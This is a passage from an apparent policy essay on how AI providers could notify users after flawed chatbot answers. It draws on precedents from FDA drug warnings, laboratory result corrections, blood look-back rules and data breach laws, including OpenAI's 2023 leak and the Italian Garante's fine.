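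Larger studies found a slow shift in the same direction. Kesselheim, Donneyong and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in prescribing and healthcare resource utilization after FDA Drug Safety Communications*, followed insurance records from 2011 to 2013, with more than 80,000 zolpidem patients in each month. Use of the lower-dose forms rose by 30%. Geller and colleagues reported a corresponding 13% fall in high-dose dispensing, which they describe as statistically significant but "clinically unremarkable". *Trend changes of national zolpidem users and exposure cases* (2021), which covered a longer period, estimated that the number of high-dose users had fallen by 59% by the end of 2018, with a larger decrease among women than men.

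The US veterans' health service is as well placed as any intermediary to pass on a warning, because it has its own prescribers and keeps central records of what they prescribe. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2013) published its own bulletin on zolpidem six days after the FDA's announcement.

In 2011, 75.9% of women veterans taking zolpidem were on more than the dose that the FDA would recommend in 2013. In 2016, three years after that guidance, 29.1% still were. *Gender Differences in Prescribing of Zolpidem in the Veterans Health Administration* (Jasuja and colleagues, 2019) reports these figures. It uses an interrupted time series to compare the trends before and after the guidance, and concludes that the guidance had a real effect.

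Some women taking a high dose of zolpidem after the warning may have needed it, since the label allows the higher dose when the lower one fails. *Long term and high dose use of zolpidem in veterans* (2021) studied patients first prescribed the drug between January 2013 and June 2014, a period almost entirely after the warning. Within six months, 41% of the women were on a high dose. It seems unlikely that so many had first tried 5 mg and found it too weak.

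The warning may also have had an unintended effect. Morrow and colleagues estimate that in the following year American pharmacies dispensed about 18% more zolpidem, measured in standard daily doses, than the earlier trend predicted. Doctors had switched to weaker tablets, as the FDA advised, but the average quantity had risen. The estimate is weaker than it looks because it relies on a comparison with earlier years in the same country, not with a country that had issued no warning. Use fell in the longer run, from 42.4 million filled zolpidem prescriptions in 2012 to 31.0 million in 2017, according to Geller and colleagues.

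### Whether fewer people came to harm

It is unclear whether the zolpidem warning made anyone safer. Geller and colleagues at the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used records from 60 hospitals to estimate how often the drug's side effects sent people to an emergency department. The rate per prescription fell by 6.7% every six months from 2010 to 2014, then rose by 13.9% every six months until the end of 2017. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the fall began three years before the warning. With only 644 cases over eight years, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

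*Trend changes of national zolpidem users and exposure cases* reports a more encouraging result, an immediate drop in zolpidem cases reported to poison centres relative to the number of people taking the drug. But poison centres and emergency departments handle different problems, and neither set of figures measures the FDA's main worry, which was women driving to work while still drowsy.

### Which warnings change behaviour

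Zolpidem seems fairly typical. In 2012 the health policy researcher Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues published a systematic review of FDA warnings. They screened 1,432 articles and found 49 that measured a warning's effects. UChicago Medicine's *Study* (2012), a summary from one author's university, calls the impact "varied and unpredictable".

Warnings about a serious danger worked best, at least when patients had an alternative. After an alert about heart risks, many patients moved from the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to safer drugs. Warnings about dangerous drug combinations worked slowly. The FDA first warned against taking the stomach drug cisapride with certain other medicines in February 1995, but large changes came only after a third alert in June 1998. Requests for extra monitoring worked least well. The FDA recommended checking patients on antipsychotic drugs for diabetes, but glucose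 testing did not change.

*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*, a set of slides that Dusetzina (2011) presented, reports that changes were more likely among new users of a drug than among people already on it, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to reach past users. This makes sense, because a doctor writing a first prescription has to choose a dose, while one renewing it may just click a button, and that habit can be strong. Nine months after the FDA restricted the use of the cholesterol drug simvastatin with certain other drugs, 41% of patients on one group of combinations and 93% on another were still getting prescriptions that broke the new rules, according to a study that Norman and colleagues cite.

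Later research has mostly found small average effects. Morrow and colleagues examined 24 warnings from the United States, Canada, Britain and Denmark, each with a comparison from another country or an earlier period. For the 20 that did not concern dosage, prescriptions fell by an average of about 6% over the following year, with a margin of error from about 1% to 11%. The changes varied widely. Before any adjustment, prescriptions of the diabetes drug pioglitazone fell by 29% after a warning about bladder cancer, while those of several other drugs rose slightly.

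An earlier review of British warnings reported changes of 11% to 34%. Morrow and colleagues suspect that it relied too heavily on a few kinds of drug, and that studies finding no effect were less likely to be published. Their suspicion fits with *Impact of safety-related regulatory action on clinical practice* (Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues, 2012), which found that better-designed studies gave more mixed results than simple before-and-after comparisons.

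Drug warnings probably work better when they tell doctors what to do. In Morrow and colleagues' sample, prescriptions fell by 11% after warnings with immediate, broadly applicable prescribing advice and by 4% after other warnings, although the difference could be due to chance. In Scotland, a 2004 warning about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia had a clearer effect than a second one in 2009. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* links this difference to how the regulator worded and distributed the warnings, and notes that warnings tend to work better when they spell out the action expected.

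### Whether anyone heard

The effects were weak partly because many people never learned what the warnings advised. Dusetzina concluded in a set of slides, based on the available surveys, that patients and physicians were "largely unaware of specific recommendations". Someone might remember hearing news about a drug without knowing whom the warning concerned or what to do.

The FDA supported research into how this happened with zolpidem. *Multimodal Analysis of FDA Drug Safety Communications*, which brings together several of these studies, found that news reports and social media passed on the key messages incompletely. Surveys and interviews also pointed to poor communication between doctors and patients, so the message could be lost both before and after it reached doctors.

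Volunteers were sometimes faster than the official channels. *Social Media Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Drug Safety Communication* reports that an editor added the new dose for women to Wikipedia's zolpidem page on the day of the announcement, citing CBS News. In April someone wrongly added that the FDA had recommended extending the cuts to men. It had asked only that labels tell doctors to consider a lower dose for them. Five years later the 2013 additions still had the same citations, none to the FDA.

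### People who stopped a drug they needed

A warning can also do harm if people react too strongly to it, or if the wrong people react. The best-known example began in 2003, when the FDA warned that antidepressants might be associated with suicidal thoughts in children and teenagers. The agency added a boxed warning in 2005 and extended it to young adults in 2007. It wanted doctors to watch these patients more closely.

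*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a systematic review, found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one had measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people received less mental health care, which the FDA had not intended. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which researchers use as a rough measure of suicide attempts, then rose markedly, as did suicide deaths. These studies are observational, so they can't rule out that something else caused the rise.

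Adults also took fewer antidepressants, although the warnings were not about them, as UChicago Medicine notes. Such spillover is apparently common when a warning singles out one group of patients. The US health research agency AHRQ's summary of the Dusetzina review, *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, describes large falls in drug use in the target group and modest ones among people not at risk.

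Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, is a similar case. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* found that varenicline use in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 38% after FDA warnings. Prescribing also fell in the veterans' health service, where managers had added safety measures. Some patients presumably avoided a side effect but kept smoking, which left most of them worse off.

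There may be more cases like these, because few researchers look for them. Goedecke (2018) reviewed 153 articles about regulatory action on medicines and found that researchers rarely evaluated effects such as patients switching to another treatment or spillover to other groups.

A badly worded AI notice could easily have the same result. Suppose a chatbot company wrote to everyone who had asked about a heart medicine, saying only that some of its answers "may have been inaccurate". Some readers would stop taking a correctly prescribed dose. The FDA told zolpidem patients to keep taking the drug until they had spoken to a health professional, and that instruction is a good model when stopping a drug suddenly could be dangerous. It would be poor advice for someone taking a dose that is far too high.

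### Deployers in the pharmacist's place

A provider that sells its model to other businesses is in the same position as a drug company. If the model gave a wrong dose through a pharmacy chain's app, the provider has to warn the chain and rely on it to warn the customers.

Past drug warnings suggest that a general bulletin to deployers would not be enough. The veterans' health service had the patients' records and sent its bulletin within a week, yet many women were still on the old dose years later. Jasuja and colleagues suggest giving feedback to individual prescribers or requiring a pharmacist to approve any high dose. A provider could similarly ask each deployer to search its logs for affected answers, contact the people who received them and report how many it reached. It could also repeat the request, since cisapride needed three alerts.

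An AI provider can change its hosted model for every deployer at once, whereas the FDA had to wait for hundreds of thousands of doctors to change their habits. But this only helps with new answers. People who already have a wrong answer are like patients on an old prescription, the group that drug warnings have been least successful in reaching.

Unlike patients taking a prescription drug, most chatbot users have no professional to help them interpret a warning. A patient on zolpidem has a doctor who prescribed the drug and a pharmacist who dispenses each refill. Either can decide whether the warning applies to this patient, explain it and discourage an overreaction. The father who copied a wrong dose onto a card asked the chatbot directly, perhaps to avoid bothering a pharmacist. A notice to him has to be clear enough to act on without help, and he will have no refill visit where someone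 might mention it.

Unlike doctors, many deployers have no professional duty to the people they serve. A pharmacy chain does, but a travel site or a homework app does not, and it may prefer not to tell customers that its assistant misled them. A laboratory that corrects a test result also depends on doctors to pass on the correction, but it knows whose result was wrong, which an AI developer may not.

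The provider of a consumer chatbot with user accounts, however, doesn't need an intermediary. It may have an email address for the father, which no maker of sleeping pills has for its patients. If the provider copied the drug system, it would give up its best means of reaching him.

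## Corrected laboratory results

A wrong laboratory result is the closest existing parallel to a wrong chatbot answer, because in both cases someone has received wrong information and may have acted on it. US regulations require laboratories to correct results they have already reported, as well as fix their machines. Laboratories can do this because the same regulations require them to keep the records needed for corrections.

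### The duty to correct a report

A federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1291(k), requires a laboratory that finds an error in a reported result to promptly notify the person who ordered the test and, where applicable, whoever is using the result. The laboratory must also promptly send them a corrected report and keep copies of both versions. The rule covers all but the simplest medical tests.

Keeping the wrong version preserves the best evidence of what the doctor believed when choosing a treatment. Under guidance for inspectors from CMS (2025), the federal agency that oversees laboratories, inspectors ask how the laboratory stops the incorrect original from going out again. A corrected report must also be clearly recognisable as a correction. A chatbot company that quietly edited old answers in users' histories would not meet that requirement. The father with the card in his medicine cupboard might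 look back at the conversation, see the right dose, and conclude that he had copied it wrongly.

The guidance defines errors broadly to include results that belong to another patient, incorrect values, and correct values printed beside the wrong normal range or a misleading interpretation. Many chatbot errors are probably like the misleading interpretations, with accurate facts but bad advice about what they mean.

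"Promptly" does not mean a fixed number of hours. Inspectors consider when the laboratory identified the error, when it told the doctor, whether it had contact details and how serious the mistake was. People can disagree about whether a laboratory was prompt enough, but the laboratory must at least be able to produce both dates.

The rule does not require the laboratory to tell the patient, who can get a copy of a completed report only by asking for it. As with drug warnings, the patient depends on a doctor to pass on the news, but a corrected report has the patient's name on it.

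### The records behind a correction

Suppose a machine that measures potassium fails its routine check on Wednesday morning. For most such tests, the laboratory must run control materials, which are samples with known values, at least once on each day it tests patients. After a failure, the rule on corrective actions in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* requires the laboratory to evaluate every patient result from the failed run and every result since the last acceptable run. If Tuesday's check was fine, the exposure window is about a day.

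The laboratory then has to find the people affected. Its request form must ask for the patient's name or a unique identifier, and for the name and address of whoever ordered the test. The laboratory must also record when it tested each specimen, and store reports so that staff can find them quickly. It needs the request forms to know where to send a correction, and the test dates to work out which patients' results may be wrong.

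A chatbot provider could copy the daily check by asking its model a fixed set of questions with known answers, repeating each question several times because the model's responses vary. The last run without errors would help to date the start of a flaw. The method would miss any error that the questions did not cover, but laboratory controls have the same limitation. To identify which users were affected, the provider would still need some record of their conversations.

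Laboratories must also tell their clients about changes that affect results or how to interpret them, whereas chatbot versions often change without notice.

Laboratories must keep test reports for at least two years, or ten for pathology, which includes the examination of tissue and cells. A laboratory that closes must arrange for its records to remain available for the rest of that time. Two years is enough for most mistakes that a daily check would catch, but some errors take much longer to discover.

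### Theranos

Theranos was a Silicon Valley company that sold blood tests, some of which it ran on its own device, the Edison. Concerns about the company from its regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), became public in January 2016. In March, CMS cited the company's California laboratory for failing to meet testing standards, employing unqualified staff and improperly reviewing patients' results, according to FDAnews' *Theranos Rescinds Two Years’ Worth of Blood-Test Results*.

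*Theranos Has Thrown Out Two Years of Blood-Test Results* (Huddleston, 2016) reports that by May the company had told CMS it was voiding every Edison result from 2014 and 2015. It had also issued tens of thousands of corrected results, some for tests run on other machines. The company told Bloomberg (2016) that it had sent the corrected results directly to patients as well as doctors. The wider public learned of the scale from The Wall Street Journal, when the oldest Edison results were about 28 months old and the newest about five.

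*Update on Theranos* (Peng, 2016) quotes a case from The Verge's coverage in which a doctor sent a patient to the emergency room because of abnormal results. The corrected report showed normal results. The correction came too late to prevent that visit, but it could still stop another doctor from treating the patient for a problem they never had.

When a laboratory voids a result instead of correcting it, the doctor loses the old figure without getting a better one. A fresh sample can't establish what the patient's blood contained in 2014, though the patient can at least repeat the test. Similarly, chatbot providers will often know that a flawed version was in use but be unable to tell whether a particular answer was wrong. They could still ask users to disregard answers on the affected subject and check again.

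The case shows two weaknesses in the laboratory rule. The first is that a laboratory only has to notify people once it detects an error, so one with poor checks may go a long time without having to tell anyone. Theranos made its corrections to try to avoid harsh sanctions, according to KFF Health News' *Theranos Issues Tens Of Thousands Of Corrected Blood-Test Reports* (2016). The second weakness is the retention period. By May 2016, the results from early 2014 were more than two years old, and a laboratory that kept reports only for the legal minimum might have been unable to identify who had received them.

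### Genetic results that change with knowledge

A laboratory can also report a result correctly and have to revise it years later. Genetic tests for cancer risk look for variants, which are differences in a person's DNA. The laboratory puts each variant into one of five categories, which range from benign to pathogenic (disease-causing), with "uncertain significance" in the middle. As evidence accumulates, laboratories move some variants to another category.

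Estimates of how often variants are reclassified vary, partly because studies cover different patients and periods. *Exploring the impact of the reclassification of a hereditary cancer syndrome gene* cites recent estimates, including one by Mersch and colleagues, that 3.6% to 12.4% of variants will be reclassified. *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* followed 1,743 people referred to two sites in Southern California and found that 16.9% had a variant reclassified. The median time to reclassification was 3.55 years and the longest was 20.2 years, so more than half of these changes came after the two-year minimum for keeping a report.

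The duty to correct errors probably does not apply here, because the original report may have been a fair reading of the evidence at the time. A fair reading would not count as a flaw in the sense used for AI systems either. The same problem will arise when a chatbot accurately describes a medical guideline that later changes.

The case for recontacting patients is strongest when a variant turns out to be dangerous. Someone with an uncertain result may get no extra screening, and without a notice may never learn that they need it. *How does re-classification of variants of unknown significance (VUS) impact the management* examined 459 patients whose variants in the BRCA genes, which affect the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, were uncertain or likely benign. Reviewers later reclassified the variants of 31 patients as harmful or likely harmful. Relatives who carried the same variant were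 then offered closer monitoring or other care. These relatives are affected third parties who could be found only through the patient or the clinic.

A downgrade can also help. In the same study, 69 patients and their relatives were no longer suspected of having a high risk of cancer after a downgrade. Reclassification was most common among ethnic minorities in the California study, so a system that never recontacts anyone would leave those groups with the most outdated results.

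There are several reasons against a general duty to notify patients. About 90% of the reclassifications in California were downgrades, and many of these would change little for a patient whose doctor had never acted on the uncertain result. Fifty-one variants changed category more than once, so patients could receive repeated and confusing letters. In the BRCA study, 46 patients had results changed from "likely benign" to "uncertain", which could worry them without giving them much to act on. A small clinic may also have no staff or budget to follow former patients for twenty years.

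Recontact also depends on several people, since the laboratory knows about the change, the clinician knows the patient, and the patient knows their current address. The danger is that each leaves recontacting the patient to the others. A firm duty to recontact patients seems easier to defend if it covers only revisions that would change their care. Other revisions would be available to patients who ask.

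### Blood look-back

Rules on donated blood go further and require a search for people who have already received it. A donor who has just caught HIV or hepatitis C may pass the screening test because the infection is not yet detectable. If a later donation tests positive, the blood centre has to trace the earlier ones, a process known as look-back.

eCFR's *Testing Requirements for Relevant Transfusion-Transmitted Infections* (21 CFR 610.46 and 610.47) sets the blood centre's deadlines. Within three calendar days of the positive screening test, the centre must search its records for the donor's earlier donations, quarantine any that are still usable, and tell hospitals to do the same. The search generally goes back to 12 months before the donor's last negative test. The centre then runs a more specific test, and has 45 days from the first positive result to tell the hospitals what it found.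 If the infection is confirmed, the hospital must make "reasonable attempts" within 12 weeks to notify the patients or their doctors.

These steps have two triggers, and AI developers could use the same approach. An unconfirmed result is enough to take stored blood out of use, which does little harm if the result proves false. People are normally told that they may have HIV only after the second test. A chatbot provider could block answers on a subject after the first credible complaint and write to past users once it had confirmed the flaw. If no further test is available, though, look-back requires notice on the basis of the screening result alone.

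The current rules require "reasonable" attempts but set no number. An earlier version of the hospital rule, which covered HIV and is reproduced on govinfo, a federal archive, required at least three attempts if the patient's doctor could not or would not pass on the news. The notification effort lasted eight weeks. A fixed number is easy to check, but a hospital could meet it by calling the same disconnected phone line three times. A "reasonable" standard is harder to enforce, but it allows an inspector to object to those repeated calls.

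*Condition of participation* (2015), the hospital rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR 482.27), says a hospital may ask the doctor to notify the patient, but must try to do it itself if the doctor is unavailable or refuses. The hospital must document each notice or attempt in the patient's medical record. The notice must explain why testing and counselling may be necessary and list places that offer them. A similar fallback would help when an AI deployer doesn't warn its customers, but only if the provider could reach them.

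Hospitals must keep records of each unit of blood for at least ten years and have a fully funded plan to transfer them if the hospital closes. Blood centres once had to keep theirs for only five years. FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Blood and Blood Components* (2007) says the period was extended to ten years because symptoms can take a long time to appear and electronic records had made it practical to search further back. The agency based the retention period on how late a warning could still help, which is a better basis than how long a complaint usually lasts.

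In 1996 the FDA recommended quarantining blood suspected of carrying hepatitis C but made no recommendation about notifying recipients, because the benefit to public health was unclear. It changed its position in 1998, after an advisory committee considered improvements in testing and treatment. Under the rule, a look-back is not a recall and does not imply that the blood centre did anything wrong. That probably makes look-backs easier to start, and a similar provision might make AI companies less afraid that a warning will be taken as an admission of fault.

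### How many people the records can reach

Good records can identify affected people decades later. *Transmission of viral hepatitis through blood transfusion in Sweden, 1968 to 2012* linked the country's computerised transfusion records to its register of infections. It found that 1,180 living recipients probably had undiagnosed hepatitis C, although donor screening had ended transmission through transfusion by 1992. Part of the method was to look for donors whose recipients had more infections than chance would predict. An AI provider might similarly trace a cluster of complaints to one version of a model.

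Reaching people is harder than identifying them. Investigators in England traced every blood component from nine donations infected with hepatitis E that screening had missed, and found that they had gone to 18 recipients. According to *Fulminant Transfusion-Associated Hepatitis E Virus Infection Despite Screening, England, 2016–2020*, three recipients had died and no information came back about eight. Of the seven with adequate follow-up, two had caught the virus from the transfusion.

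An Austrian project similarly searched old laboratory results for people whose most recent test had shown hepatitis C in their blood, so that clinics could offer them modern treatment. *A systematic PCR record‐based re‐call of HCV‐RNA‐positive people enables re‐linkage to care* reports that the search found 5,695 people, of whom 34% had died and 13% had no valid phone number or address. That left 3,005 to recall, including 1,171 who reported that earlier treatment had worked. Clinics reached 617 people and offered them an appointment. Of these, 417 attended and 397 began treatment, and later tests confirmed that at least 326 had cleared the virus.

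## Data breach notification

A company that leaks customer data can often trace the people affected more easily than a laboratory can, because the leaked file usually contains their names and email addresses. Breach law already applies to chatbot companies, unlike the rules on recalls and laboratory results. OpenAI has written to users about leaks at least twice.

### Two notices in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets separate duties to notify the data protection authority and the people affected by a personal data breach. It defines such a breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. Article 33 requires a company to notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company can send missing details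 later. It must also record every breach, including those it decides not to report, so that the authority can check that decision.

The company must notify the affected people themselves only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The law (*Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*) requires this notice "without undue delay" and in plain language. The notice must explain what happened, whom to contact, the likely consequences and what the company is doing about them. *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*, guidance from the Spanish regulator AEPD, leaves the company to assess the risk.

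Using two thresholds makes sense because a regulator can act on an incomplete report, while a customer told only that "an incident" has occurred can do little except worry. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies 96 hours to notify regulators and requiring that notice only for high-risk breaches. This would reduce paperwork for companies, but regulators would hear about fewer breaches that companies had judged too low-risk to tell customers about.

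Article 34 has three exceptions. A company need not notify people if the data was unreadable to outsiders, for example because it was encrypted, or if the company has since made the high risk unlikely to materialise. If notifying people individually would take disproportionate effort, the company may instead make a public announcement, which must inform them "in an equally effective manner" (text as reproduced by activeMind.legal). If a company stays silent, the regulator can order it to notify people.

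The second exception would be dangerous in a rule about chatbot errors. A company can remove the risk from leaked passwords by resetting them all before a thief uses one, but repairing a model doesn't remove the risk from its past outputs. Legislators who borrowed this exception would have to make clear that a repair doesn't qualify for it.

### American breach laws

Every US state has its own breach notification law. California's was the first, taking effect in 2003, and many others resemble it. Hospitals, health insurers and their contractors must also follow a federal rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law. HIPAA generally doesn't cover consumer chatbots, even when people ask them about their health.

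| Law | When individuals must be told | Deadline | Substitute notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The breach is likely to create a high risk to them | Without undue delay | A public announcement that is equally effective |
| California | An unauthorised person has acquired listed kinds of unencrypted data | 30 days from discovery, since January 2026 | Email where available, a website notice for 30 days, and statewide media |
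| HIPAA | Unsecured health data is involved, unless an assessment shows a low probability of compromise | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | For ten or more people, 90 days on the home page or a notice in major media, with a free phone number |

Breach notification laws differ more in what triggers notice than in their deadlines. California's law covers a name combined with other listed data, such as a Social Security number, a medical detail, or a card number and its security code. A company can check such a list quickly, but the breach of an embarrassing conversation that contains nothing on the list may not require notice. HIPAA instead presumes that people must be told about a breach unless the hospital shows why they need not be.

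California lets a company use substitute notice when it lacks contact details, or when individual notice would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people. Oddly, this allows less personal notice for the largest leaks, although the company must still email those whose addresses it has. Notifying the users of a popular chatbot would easily exceed either threshold. HIPAA instead requires a hospital to alert prominent local media as well as write to the patients when a breach affects more than 500 residents of a state. This seems a better model when addresses may be out of date.

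### What the notices achieve

US states adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, which let Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimate the laws' effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* They compared identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, across states from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

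This benefit is modest, and it may not come from the letters. A company that has to disclose its breaches has a reason to prevent them, so the laws could reduce theft even if every customer ignored the notice. The measure is also rough, since many victims never report to the Commission, and publicity about breaches might prompt others to report. For AI, the effect on companies could be valuable in itself. A provider that expected to write to a million people about a bad answer might well test its answers more carefully.

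Many people don't know that their data has leaked. Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *"Now I'm a bit angry"*, asked 413 people online for their email addresses and used the lookup site Have I Been Pwned to find breaches that had exposed them. About 73% had been in at least one breach. Each of these people saw up to three of their own breaches, and as a group they had been unaware of 74% of the ones they saw. This figure isn't a failure rate for notices, because some people had presumably received a notice and forgotten it, and the law may not have required one in every case. But it suggests that people who have been in a breach often don't know they should respond to it.

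Breach notices are often hard to use. *You "Might" Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analysed 161 notices that companies had sent to American consumers. The notices were long, required advanced reading skills, and often hedged about whether the reader was affected. The hedging may be honest, because a company often knows that a file was exposed without knowing whether anyone opened it. Chatbot providers would often have to hedge about who was affected too, because their models' answers vary.

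Estimates of how many people act after a data breach depend heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (2016), a RAND survey of about 2,000 American adults, 62% of those who had received a notice said they had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. *(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) instead used real passwords observed on volunteers' computers. Of 63 people with accounts at breached sites, a third changed their password there, and only 13% did so within three months of the announcement. The sample is small, and some of them may not have heard about the breach, but I still expect behaviour on a computer to be a better guide than what people remember doing.

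The wording of a notice can help somewhat. Zou and colleagues (2024) tested different notices on 1,386 people whose passwords had leaked. People who read about both the possible consequences and how to change the password were more likely to change it than those who got a plain notice, though many still didn't. This fits the experience of the Takata recall and drug warnings.

### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

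At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a change to its servers that set off a bug in an open-source software library. Some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a newly created conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment information belonging to 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* lists this information as names, email and payment addresses, card types and expiry dates, and the last four digits of card numbers. The company believed very few people's details had reached a stranger.

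OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and fixed the bug the same day. It told the Irish data protection authority on 23 March and emailed the people affected on 24 March, according to its account in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority. Of the people affected, 440 were in Italy. Everyone else could read about the leak in a public post.

OpenAI had to search its logs and combine several sources of data to identify the affected users, and it improved its logging afterwards. Working out who was affected was still fairly simple, because the company knew when the leak had begun and which pages and emails could have shown someone else's details.

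It is less clear whether people whose conversation titles had leaked were notified individually. The public post mentions individual notices only for payment information, and OpenAI described the breach to the Garante as one affecting Plus subscribers. The post may therefore have been the only notice given to users of the free version. A title about a rash or a divorce can be more sensitive than four digits of a card number, although a stranger who saw it might not know whose it was.

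OpenAI maintained that the breach did not create a high risk and that it had emailed users voluntarily. When the Garante opened its case, it suggested that the emails amounted to an admission of high risk. I think this reasoning is unfortunate, since a company's lawyers could easily conclude that it's safer not to write to users. The American rules on tracing donated blood avoid this problem by not treating a search for past recipients as a sign of wrongdoing.

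### Leaks at suppliers

In November 2025, data leaked from Mixpanel, a company that supplied OpenAI with web analytics, mostly for the site where developers manage their use of OpenAI's models. Mixpanel discovered on 9 November that an attacker had copied a file of customer information. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI published a notice the next day and began emailing the affected organisations and users, according to its *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

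The file contained names, email addresses, rough locations and browser details, but no conversations or passwords. Once OpenAI had the file, it could use the email addresses to warn the people affected. For the 16 days before that, it depended on its supplier to learn whom to warn. A pharmacy whose app gave wrong doses would depend on its model provider in a similar way.

The public notice was also less accurate than the emails. It originally described the people affected as users of the developer service. On 19 December OpenAI added that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site. The company said it had identified and notified all of them in the original round of emails. But for three weeks, a ChatGPT user who relied on the public notice could reasonably have concluded that it didn't concern them. Any substitute notice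 carries this risk, because readers have to work out for themselves whether they are affected.

OpenAI advised people to watch for phishing, meaning messages that imitate a trusted sender to steal information, and to treat unexpected emails with caution. The advice was sensible, but OpenAI sent it partly by email to people who weren't expecting it. Vehicle owners mistook some genuine recall notices for scams, and a chatbot user who has just read about phishing may be even more suspicious. A message inside the user's account would be easier to trust.

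OpenAI had a stronger way to make people act after a 2026 attack reached its signing keys, which let a computer verify that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* explains that the company replaced the keys and told Mac users to update by 12 June if they wanted their apps to keep working. Like Australia's refusal to register unrepaired cars, this gave people a reason to act even if they didn't care about the danger. An AI provider could ask a returning user to acknowledge a correction before starting a new conversation, though it can't switch off a card in someone's medicine cupboard.

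### The Italian decision

Italy's regulator, the Garante, learned of the ChatGPT leak from the press. Its investigation soon expanded from the leak to how OpenAI had trained its models on personal data, whether it kept children out, and whether ChatGPT made false statements about people. On 20 December 2024, the Garante announced the outcome, a €15 million fine and an order for OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign (*Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation*, 2024).

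Only €320,000 of the fine was for failing to notify the Garante of the leak. OpenAI had told the Irish authority and assumed it would share the information. But OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU at the time, so in the Garante's view the Irish authority had no special role and Italy was entitled to its own notice. The Garante rated this violation as minor because few Italians were affected, the data was fairly ordinary, and OpenAI had acted quickly and had told one regulator.

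A much larger part, €5.68 million, was for mishandling an earlier information campaign. In April 2023 the Garante had required OpenAI, as a condition of ChatGPT's return to Italy, to use radio, television, newspapers and the internet to tell people that it had probably used their data for training. OpenAI was supposed to agree on the content with the Garante first, but in May it arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, bought space in two newspapers and put up a web page without that agreement. It later offered to add radio and television messages. The Garante replied that it could not judge the reach of the online part, and that the rest was unlikely to reach the intended audience.

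The terms for the second campaign were stricter. The Garante would approve the content beforehand, and the campaign would have to explain how ChatGPT collected data about users and non-users and how people could object or have their data deleted. Although the campaign was not about the leak, it resembles substitute notice because nobody had a list of the people concerned. ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, but the Garante thought the training data might cover anyone in the country with information about them online. The order specified the media and the duration but set no target for how many people should learn of their rights, so a campaign could have met every term and still reached few of them.

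The campaign never ran, because OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended it. In March 2025 the court in Rome hearing the appeal suspended the fine too, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the entire decision, ruling that the Garante no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an EU base generally answers to the authority in that country, and the court held that a case still in progress must move there.

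The Garante had sent violations that were still going on to Ireland and kept those that had ended before February 2024. The Tribunale di Roma rejected this distinction, reasoning that it would require examining the merits of a case to find out who could decide it. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI should have notified the Garante of the leak, or on any other alleged violation. The Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website. The court published its full reasoning on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

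Who can act now is disputed. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a summary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, presumes that the Irish authority will take up the alleged violations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary by legal scholars, doubts that it can, because OpenAI had no Irish base when the conduct took place. If that is right, a company could release a product from outside the EU, set up an office there once regulators had begun to investigate, and leave no authority able to punish what it did at launch. The scholars' objection seems to me more serious than the court's reasonable worry about uncertainty, because a duty to notify does little if nobody can enforce it during the months when a new product is most likely to go wrong.

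### A leaked answer and a wrong answer

Suppose the father who asked a chatbot about a medicine gets the right dose, but a bug shows the conversation and his name to a stranger. If his questions disclosed an illness, the risk to him could well be high, and the company would then have to tell him under Article 34. Now suppose nobody else sees the conversation, but the dose is wrong. This mistake is much more likely to put someone in hospital, but security has not failed, so neither Article 33 nor Article 34 applies, and the company may not have to tell him.

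The GDPR does cover wrong answers about identifiable people, because it requires companies to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. The Garante alleged that ChatGPT's false statements about people broke this rule, and passed the question to Ireland. OpenAI replied that it warns users about errors. It also said that when someone complains, it tries to correct the model or else stops it from giving out that person's information, both of which affect only future answers.

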